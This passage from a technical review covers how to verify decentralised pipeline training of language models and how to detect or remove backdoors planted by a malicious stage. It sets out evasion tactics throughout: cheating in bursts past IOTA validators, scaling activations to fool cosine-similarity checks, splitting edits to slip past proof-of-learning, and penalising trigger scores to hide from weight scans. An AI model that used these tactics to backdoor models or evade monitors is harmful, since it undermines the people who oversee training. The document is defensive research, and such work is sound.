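A forward pass takes about a third of the computation in a training step, so repeating only that pass would add about a third to the total. Repeating the backward pass as well would double it. Each worker would also need memory for two stages instead of one, which partly defeats the purpose of dividing the model. Each activation would have to be sent to two stages, doubling what workers download in the forward pass.

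Dolatabadi and colleagues give a speed of 6,483 tokens per second for this defence with duplicated work, and 12,966 for their own statistical monitoring. They call the comparison conceptual, and the first figure is exactly half the second, so they assumed the halving rather than measuring it. In their example, 160 of 320 workers train and the other 160 repeat the training. Lu and colleagues' stages check one another instead of using separate checkers, but full duplication would require about the same total work. If the stages repeated only forward passes, the same reasoning would give about 9,700 tokens per second. Lu and colleagues measured perplexity and loss in their experiments, but not throughput.

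### Checking a random sample

A spot check repeats only some of a worker's steps. If the operator checks each step with probability q, and a worker falsifies k steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

| Share of steps checked | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 100 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

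If the operator checks 5% of steps, a free-rider loses money on average when the penalty for being caught is more than 20 times the saving from one false step. An attacker who needs only a few steps is harder to stop. The pipeline backdoor needed ten additions to the weights, so checking 5% of steps would miss all of them 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the operator would have to check about 26% of steps. Even if a check caught one, other workers might already have trained on the attacker's output, and the operator would have to restore earlier weights.

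The worker must not know in advance which steps the operator will check. It must also commit to its answers, for example by publishing a hash of them, before it finds out. Otherwise it could send false values to the next stage and correct ones to the checker.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this kind for the Macrocosmos network. A validator picks a worker at random and copies its weights and optimiser state at a point when the stage's workers synchronise. It then repeats part of the worker's training and compares the results. Workers are not told when a validator is watching. They earn rewards for the backward passes they complete, and each reward counts for only a limited time.

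The formula applies differently here because a validator watches one worker for a whole period. If three validators watched 60 workers, each worker would have a 5% chance of being watched in any period. Ten false steps spread over ten periods would still give a 40% chance of detection, but ten in one period would give only 5%. An attacker would therefore do better to cheat in bursts. Quinque and colleagues made the watching period as short as possible so that validators could cover more workers, and this also limits the advantage of cheating in bursts.

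IOTA's validators compare activations by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This tolerates rounding differences but ignores how large the numbers are. A worker that multiplied its activation by 100 would still score a perfect 1, although the enlarged activation would prevent the network from learning much from the batch. If the threshold were 0.99, a worker could also add an error at right angles to the true activation, up to 14% of its magnitude. Comparing magnitudes as well as directions would stop the first attack, and a higher threshold would limit the second. Quinque and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and do not report how much computation validation requires.

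### Settling a disagreement

When two workers get different results from the same calculation, refereed delegation determines which is right without repeating the whole calculation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to neural networks. A client gives the same training job to at least two providers and is guaranteed the correct result if at least one of them is honest.

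If their final results differ, a referee finds the first point of disagreement in two phases:

1. The providers send hashes of the model's state at regular intervals. The referee finds the first interval in which they disagree, and the providers rerun it with more closely spaced hashes. They repeat this until they reach a single training step. With 20 intervals each time, three rounds are enough for a run of 8,000 steps, and each provider repeats less than 6% of its work.
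2. The providers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, including the optimiser's update. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ. If they agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. But the method works only if honest providers produce numbers that are identical to the last bit, because even a tiny difference changes a hash completely. Arun and colleagues therefore built RepOps, a library that performs additions in a fixed order on every processor. The table shows how much longer RepOps takes than ordinary software.

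| Model | Task | Processor | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | Training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT | Training | A100 | 312% |
| Llama-1B | Training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama-1B | Training | A100 | 67% |
| Llama-8B | Fine-tuning adapters | A100 | 126% |

Two providers training Llama-1B would need about 3.3 times the processor time of a single ordinary run on A100s, and about 9.5 times on the older T4s. The library supports only 32-bit numbers, while large models usually train with faster 16-bit numbers, so the real overhead would be higher.

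Arun and colleagues made programs reproducible only on a single processor and left pipeline parallelism to future work. A pipeline stage that fits on one processor avoids part of this difficulty. Two workers could process the same microbatches for one stage while the trusted server recorded a hash of every message they received. This could improve Lu and colleagues' defence, in which an alarm already means that two workers disagree about one stage. With reproducible operations, the server could act as referee and identify the dishonest worker, so it would not need to bypass both. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and it would not help if the two workers colluded.

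Refereed delegation is a form of optimistic verification, in which a result stands unless someone successfully challenges it. Some blockchains also work this way. In training, each step builds on earlier ones, so a successful late challenge means discarding all the work done since the disputed step.

A different optimistic method, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, lets an auditor replay a training run on other hardware. The trainer computes in higher precision, rounds the results, and records the rounding decisions that another processor might make differently. Arun and colleagues report that training GPT-2 this way took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, a smaller slowdown than with RepOps. But the 1.5-billion-parameter version produced 18 megabytes of rounding records per step, and the method relies on rounding errors always staying within the extra digits.

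Proof-of-learning lets a verifier check training without repeating all of it. The trainer saves the model's weights at intervals, and the verifier repeats the intervals in which the weights changed most. The method assumes that honest training changes weights only slightly at a time. Arun and colleagues consider it suitable only for low-value tasks, because it lacks rigorous guarantees and other researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on it.

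One weakness is that an attacker can predict which parts the verifier will repeat. Each of the ten additions in the pipeline backdoor was probably larger than an ordinary step, so the verifier might have chosen to repeat it. An attacker who knew how the verifier chooses could split the same change into hundreds of smaller additions.

### Cryptographic proofs

A worker could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof that its calculation was correct, as ZORRO's clients do for their own checks. The verifier then doesn't have to repeat the calculation or rely on a second worker or an honest majority. However, Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation.

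Proving that a model was trained correctly is harder than proving that it was run correctly once, because training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and carries information from one step to the next (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare their system with earlier ones, including ZKAudit and Kaizen, which prove individual training steps.

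| System | What it proves | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The loss of a finished model on 512 tokens | Several language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The same | A larger language model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

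Proving 750 training steps, as many as in the backdoored fine-tuning run, would take Kaizen more than a week, even for a network with only 10.1 million parameters. Verifying each proof takes only 0.13 seconds.

zkLLMPoT handles models over a thousand times larger because it proves something much weaker. It shows that a particular set of weights gives a particular loss on text chosen by an auditor, but nothing about how the trainer obtained those weights. A backdoored model with a normal loss would pass. The timings are also estimates, since Liang and colleagues added up measurements of separate operations on synthetic numbers.

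A worker running a pipeline stage could in principle use similar techniques to prove that it computed each activation correctly. But it would first have to commit to its weights, which took 138 to 206 seconds for the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A finished model requires only one commitment, but the worker would have to make a new one at every training step because its weights change.

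Random sampling can reduce the number of proofs needed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that require proofs only for randomly chosen parts of training. As with an ordinary spot check, their chance of catching a few false steps depends on how much of the training they sample.

Rounding is also a problem for proofs, because most systems convert a network's numbers to whole-number arithmetic and so prove a rounded version of the calculation. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets both the worker and the verifier compute approximately. The method accepts an answer whose error is at most Δ₀ and, with high probability, rejects one whose error exceeds a larger limit Δ. It guarantees nothing about errors between the two limits, which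 an attacker could try to exploit. The results are theoretical and cover only calculations made up of additions and multiplications, whereas transformers also use functions such as exponentials.

### Freivalds' check and trusted hardware

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the work in a transformer, and a check devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds can test a product without repeating it. To test whether AB = C, the verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether

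A(Br) = Cr.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a worker reports 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), and the error goes unnoticed. For any wrong product, at least half of the possible choices of r expose the error, so the chance that 20 independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million.

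For 4,096 tokens and a square weight matrix of width 5,120 (the width of the activations in Pluralis-8B), one test takes about 1,600 times less arithmetic than the multiplication, and twenty tests take about 80 times less.

The method works on one stage alone, but the verifier needs the weights and the inputs and outputs of every multiplication, not just the activation the stage sends on. Each Llama layer multiplies by seven weight matrices, so a worker would have to send far more data. The verifier would also have to recompute the steps between multiplications. Because of rounding, it could check only that the two sides were approximately equal, which would again let small errors through.

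Another approach is to use trusted hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to alter, then sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. An operator could check that a worker was running the correct training program, including the optimiser, without repeating any of the computation. This would be a stronger version of the software check that Pluralis-8B made when workers joined.

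Hardware attestation would work on a single stage, since it concerns one machine. But it would exclude many of the cheap consumer processors that make open pipelines attractive. The operator would also have to trust the manufacturer, and an attacker who physically holds the machine might break the protection.

### Why the weight update needs checking too

A verifier that repeats a worker's calculation using the worker's current weights cannot detect an edit to those weights, such as Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor. If stage 2 in the three-weight example sets its weight to −1 and sends −1, the verifier also gets −1.

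To catch the edit, a verifier must also check that the new weights follow from the old ones:

θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, Gₜ, mₜ),

where Gₜ is the weight gradient at step t, mₜ is the optimiser's stored information, and Opt is the update rule. The steps must also join up, so that the weights at the end of one step are those at the start of the next. Otherwise the attacker could make its change between steps. A worker could commit to its state by publishing a hash after every step, although Arun and colleagues found that hashing the weights and optimiser state took about 2.5 seconds for Llama-1B and 15 seconds for Llama-8B.

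A verifier that examined only stage 2's weights would also miss a false activation gradient that stage 2 sent back, because stage 2's own weight gradient would still be correct. This may be one reason Dolatabadi and colleagues describe checks based on saved weights as ineffective against their attacks. A worker could publish a hash of the correct message and send a different one, so the verifier must compare the hash with what the next stage received.

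| Method | Can it check one stage alone? | Does it reveal an edited weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating messages from the worker's current weights | Yes | No |
| IOTA's validators | Yes | Only if the worker makes the edit while watched and the validator compares weights closely enough |
| Refereed delegation | In principle, but tested only on whole models | Yes, if one provider is honest |
| Proof-of-learning | In principle | Only if the verifier repeats the part of training that contains the edit |
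| Zero-knowledge proof of a training step | In principle | Yes, if the proofs cover every step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a finished model's loss | No | No |
| Freivalds' check | Yes | Only if the verifier also checks the weight gradient and repeats the optimiser's update |
| Trusted hardware | Yes | Yes, if the weights stay inside the protected program |

For IOTA's validators, comparing how a stage's weights had changed since the last synchronisation would be a much more sensitive test for a backdoor than comparing the weights themselves. A backdoor changes the weights by only a small fraction of their size, so the cosine similarity between the edited and correct weights would be almost 1.

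Lu and colleagues' copies could reveal an edited weight, depending on how the copies are updated. Stage s knows the input to stage s − 1 and computes the activation gradient that it sends back to that stage. It can therefore calculate the weight gradient of its copy and update the copy without help from stage s − 1. The rule for bypassed stages suggests that the copies work this way, because stage s − 2 would not need to freeze its weights while its copy was offline if it could send the new weights later.

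If each copy updates itself, an edit by stage s − 1 never reaches the copy held by stage s. Stage s − 1 and the copy would then give different outputs on the next forward pass, and stage s would raise an alarm if the difference exceeded the tolerance. Adding the backdoor in smaller portions would not help the attacker much, because the copy would receive none of them and the difference would keep growing.

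If stage s instead refreshed its copy from stage s − 1, the attacker's edits would enter the copy and the outputs would match again. Comparing the two sets of weights before each refresh would prevent this if rounding differences were small enough to tell apart from an edit. But if the two stages colluded, the second could also add the backdoor to its copy, and no later stage would detect it. These are deductions from the design, as Lu and colleagues did not test an attacker who edits weights, and Ersoy and colleagues did not test their attack against duplicated layers.

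## Detecting and removing a backdoor in a tampered stage

An operator who verified every weight update could catch a worker that edits its own stage. The open Pluralis runs had no such check, so the operator of a run like these could finish training with a stage that sent normal-looking messages throughout but has a backdoor in its weights. The operator can still use existing methods to search the messages, the weights or the finished model for a backdoor. But the only defence anyone has tried against a backdoor planted from a single stage is further safety training, and the backdoor survived it.

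### Why normal messages prove little

SENTINEL, the monitoring system built by Dolatabadi and colleagues, compares each worker's messages with a running average. For activations, the verifier node at a stage computes

mₜ = 0.9mₜ₋₁ + 0.1h̄ₜ,

where h̄ₜ is the average activation across the stage's replicas at step t. It measures the distance between each new activation and this average in four ways, one of which counts flipped signs. It flags a worker if any distance is far outside the range of honest distances over the past 100 steps. A worker is out after five violations, or at once if the deviation is extreme, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel a violation.

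A backdoor changes a stage's output most when the trigger is present, and ordinary training text rarely contains the trigger. The running average also adapts to lasting shifts. The single-stage attack adds to the weights every 25 steps, and if the attacker is the stage's only worker, the average absorbs about 93% of any lasting shift before the next addition (1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93). The system also needs a warm-up with only honest workers, usually 1,000 steps, which is longer than the whole backdoored fine-tuning run.

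In Dolatabadi and colleagues' own tests, the monitoring caught none of the workers that flipped the signs of activation gradients, and none of those that added noise to activations in a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The loss rose only slightly in these cases, which fits their theorem that undetected attackers can move training only a limited distance from a point where the loss is flat. This suggests that undetected attackers can do little to disrupt training, but it does not rule out backdoors, which can leave the loss normal. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL does not address.

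The SENTINEL experiments included an attacker who knew how the monitoring worked and steadily pushed their messages towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught every worker that did this. However, the attack replaced the true activation with an old running average, and without a defence it raised the loss to 7.78, about as high as sending random values did. A backdoored stage would be much harder to spot because it leaves ordinary activations nearly intact.

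### Clipping, noise and clustering

Defences against backdoors in federated learning rely on the server receiving each participant's update before applying it. Norm clipping shortens any update Δ that is longer than a limit S:

Δ ← Δ · min(1, S/‖Δ‖).

Limiting the size of updates counters model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges its update so that it survives averaging. In a pipeline, the worker applies its own update, so a trusted party would need the stage's weights before and after each step to measure the change. It would not need other workers' updates for comparison, but it would need a limit based on honest training.

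A patient attacker could probably stay under that limit. The whole backdoor vector should be between 22 and 500 times as long as an ordinary update. If the attacker spread it over all 750 steps of the real run, at right angles to the honest updates, each update would be between 0.04% and 20% longer. Nobody has tested whether a backdoor added so gradually would still work.

A federated server can also add random noise to the combined update to try to disrupt whatever remains of the backdoor after clipping. In a pipeline with one worker per stage, the operator would need to receive the attacker's weights before adding noise to them. Adding noise to the honest stages instead looks unpromising. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, filled the first 13 layers of eight backdoored models with noise as large as an ordinary fine-tuning update. The backdoors, which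 lay in later layers, still worked 100% of the time.

Clustering groups updates by direction and discards a group that differs from the majority. It needs many updates to the same layers, which replicas can provide. If only one worker trains those layers, the only updates to compare are its own from different steps. These might still reveal the published attack, which adds multiples of one vector to ten updates and would make them resemble one another more than honest updates do. Smaller additions would make the resemblance weaker.

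### Comparing the weights of replicas

If replicas start from the same weights and apply the same averaged gradient, the honest ones stay identical apart from rounding, so even a small edit stands out. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in seven replicas and 0.530 in the attacker's. The average is 0.504, but the median is 0.500, so taking the median of every weight removes the edit as long as most replicas are honest. If the replicas instead train separately between averages, honest values might range from 0.47 to 0.53, and the attacker's value would look ordinary.

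An operator that runs its own replica of each stage could skip the comparison. Dolatabadi and colleagues advise keeping at least one trusted worker in every stage, partly because volunteers may disconnect. In their example, the operator runs 40 of 320 workers. When replicas average gradients, the operator could exclude weights that an attacker has edited directly by building the finished model only from trusted copies. An attacker could still hide a backdoor in the gradients, so the operator would also need robust aggregation. Nobody appears to have tested either approach against a backdoor in a pipeline.

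When only one device holds a stage, the operator has no second copy to compare it with. In fine-tuning, though, the operator does have the published weights the stage started from.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar uses those starting weights to look for a trigger without running the suspect model. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model. Let xₖ be the input that token k produces at that matrix's layer in the original model. The length of ΔW·xₖ measures how strongly the change acts on token k. Averaging this length over the matrices that take the layer's input gives a score σ(k).

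Clean fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar standardises the score:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of token k's score in comparisons between clean models. The method scans the first nine layers and names the token with the highest z in any of them. It needs about six clean fine-tuned models, which need not share the suspect's task.

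The table shows how often the method named part of the true trigger in two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

| What the attacker did | Triggers found |
|---|---|
| Trained all layers | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first 6 layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left them unchanged, then trained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Left the first 13 unchanged, then filled them with noise or a clean model's update | 0 of 16 |
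| Trained all layers with a penalty for a high score on the trigger | 0 of 8 |

In a related detection test, the method flagged two of six clean models. After Khilar rescaled the models' updates to a standard size, the method flagged none. With only six models, the true false-alarm rate after rescaling could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

The attackers who left early layers unchanged are the closest tested equivalent of a pipeline attacker. Ersoy and colleagues gave their attacker layers 5 to 8 of 16. The scan covers those layers but almost none of the next stage, which holds layers 9 to 12. An attacker there would resemble the one in the table's fifth row, and honest workers would apply clean updates to the earlier layers. An attacker could also add the penalty from the last row while preparing the backdoor on its private copy, since computing it requires only the original model.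 In Khilar's tests, the penalty did not reduce attack success or ordinary accuracy. The trigger still ranked first at some layer in all eight models, so a better way of combining the layers' rankings might recover the trigger.

Any search of the weights may also miss some backdoors. Khilar cites proofs that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, even if the tester can read every weight. The proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, as the sole holder of a stage can. However, they cover only particular kinds of network, and none covers a language model.

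### Scanning the finished model for unknown triggers

Other scanners run the assembled model, so they can be used however it was trained. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one based on three observations. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples used to poison them, their attention concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and partial versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model to leak memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how much they behave like triggers. According to *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the leaked text often includes a full poisoning example.

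*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. In six other models, the trigger made the model write insecure code, which varies from prompt to prompt. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of these.

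The single-stage backdoor also produces varied output, since the model answers each dangerous request differently. It may leak fewer of the poisoning examples, because only the attacker's stage trained on them. The scanner could still work if the trigger captures the model's attention, which would be easy to test.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. The 2026 paper *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the leaking approach on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and reports that only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger of this kind, which succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

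An operator without access to the weights can only search for a backdoor by prompting. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each of six backdoored models its own output as the next prompt. This found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% when the prompt stayed the same, and gave false alarms in 0.17% of attempts on clean models. In one of the six models, neither method found a trigger.

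It is also unclear what should count as a backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that "Respond Spanish:" changes a normal model's behaviour much as a trigger would, and argues that a defender must know the attacker's aim to avoid many false alarms. Even a defender who knows the aim may not find the real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) searched for strings that made backdoored models produce harmful answers. Most of the strings it found were gibberish unrelated to the real trigger, yet they worked almost as well. Such a string might also produce harmful answers in a clean model, so a defender should test it on a clean model before accusing anyone.

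### Watching activations while the model is in use

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. It can detect when a backdoor becomes active, even if nobody has identified the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that did this in deliberately backdoored models with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

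That figure can still mean many false alarms. If a probe caught 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of normal ones, and one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Verifier nodes could run a probe on the messages between stages, but it would find little during training, when the trigger rarely appears, and would be more useful after release.

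Detecting a trigger doesn't show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some features of the activations identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing other features from the residual connection did suppress the switch.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

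In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that backdoors could survive a range of safety-training methods. Several groups have since removed backdoors from small models more successfully. One method, targeted latent adversarial training, pushes a model's activations towards the unwanted behaviour and trains it to respond safely anyway, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared six defences against them. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a random string, or that used a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The table gives the percentage of triggered requests that the model did not refuse.

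| Defence | Random string | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning half the adapter's weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW (trains for consistency between layers) | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR (trains against harmful internal changes) | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

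When BEEAR worked best, it also reduced the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. Pruning removed the smallest weights, which the backdoor presumably didn't depend on.

Fine-tuning on refusals is the closest match to the safety training that Ersoy and colleagues tried, which reduced their backdoor's success from 94% to just over 60%. That is within the range in the table. The models and training differ, but the comparison suggests that backdoors commonly persist and that planting them from a single stage contributes little to their persistence.

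In the dummy-backdoor method, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. This training also weakens the unknown backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues attribute this to shared mechanisms. In the middle and later layers, different triggers changed the activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.6 to 1.0. Lin, Yu and colleagues also report in *Backdoor Collapse* that known and unknown backdoors cluster together inside a model, and they use this to remove both.

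The method might work on a single-stage backdoor. The attacker prepares its stage while the later stages are frozen, so the backdoor has to act through whatever those stages already use to refuse or comply. But the defender must guess the attacker's aim. Using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

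*BackFlush* (2026) reports removing backdoors without such knowledge, and its better version cuts the attack's success rate from 95–99% to below 1%. It also detects backdoored models, including a version of Llama-3.2-1B, by planting new backdoors and checking whether the model learns them unusually easily. Ersoy and colleagues attacked the chat version of the same model, so their backdoored model would be a natural one to test *BackFlush* on.

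### Replacing or retraining one stage

An operator who knows which stage was tampered with can restore that stage's weights from before the run. In the published attack, every malicious addition is in one stage, so this would remove all of them. The only remaining effect would be what the honest stages learned while training alongside the altered one, which probably includes little about a trigger that rarely appeared in their training.

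One of Khilar's results seems to contradict this. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time. But Khilar's attacker could train many layers, so the other layers could still produce the backdoor behaviour.

The restored stage would also lose its legitimate fine-tuning. If it is the second of four, each step of retraining it would take about two-thirds of the computation of an ordinary training step, because each example must still pass forward through all four stages and gradients must pass back through the last two. The operator would also need trustworthy machines for the other stages.

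Identifying the tampered stage is easier with a working trigger. The operator could restore one stage at a time and see when the trigger stops working, much as researchers swapped layers between image classifiers to locate a backdoor. Without a trigger, the operator could replace every stage that strangers held, but this would discard most of what they contributed.

### What has been tried, and a test that would settle it

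| Defence | Tried on a single-stage backdoor? | Usable if one worker holds the stage? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message monitoring | No | Doubtful | Trusted verifiers and an honest warm-up |
| Norm clipping | No | In principle | The stage's weights after every update |
| Added noise | No | Only after handover | Noise that harms the backdoor more than the model |
| Clustering updates | No | Weakly | Many comparable updates |
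| Median of weights | No | No | Mostly honest replicas |
| Using a trusted replica's weights | No | No | One trusted worker per stage |
| Reading the trigger from weights | No | Yes | The original model and clean fine-tuned versions |
| Scanning the finished model | No | Yes | The assembled model |
| Activation probes | No | Yes | Monitoring after release |
| Safety training | Yes; over 60% success remained | Yes | Examples of safe answers |
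| Dummy backdoor | No | Yes | A correct guess at the attacker's aim |
| Replacing a stage | No | Yes | Knowing which stage to replace |

One experiment could fill in most of the second column. It would take fairly little compute, because the attacked model has only one billion parameters and the run was short. One team would produce 60 clean models and 60 backdoored ones, varying the attacker's stage, the size of the additions, the aim of the backdoor and the number of replicas. A second team would apply the detection methods without knowing which models were backdoored. If a method raised no false alarms on the 60 clean models, the teams could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below 5%.

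The second team would apply each removal method to copies of the same backdoored models, and to clean models as a control. One safety training run should use the attacker's higher learning rate. The teams would measure how often the models give unsafe answers with and without the trigger, and the loss on the fine-tuning text. In a final round, the attackers would know the defences and could, for example, train with Khilar's penalty.

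Replacing the attacker's stage would show whether the backdoor had spread to the honest stages. If the rate of unsafe answers to triggered prompts fell to about 20%, the level in Ersoy and colleagues' clean model, the backdoor would have stayed within the attacker's stage. If the rate remained well above 20%, the honest stages would have absorbed part of the backdoor, and the operator would have to restore them too.
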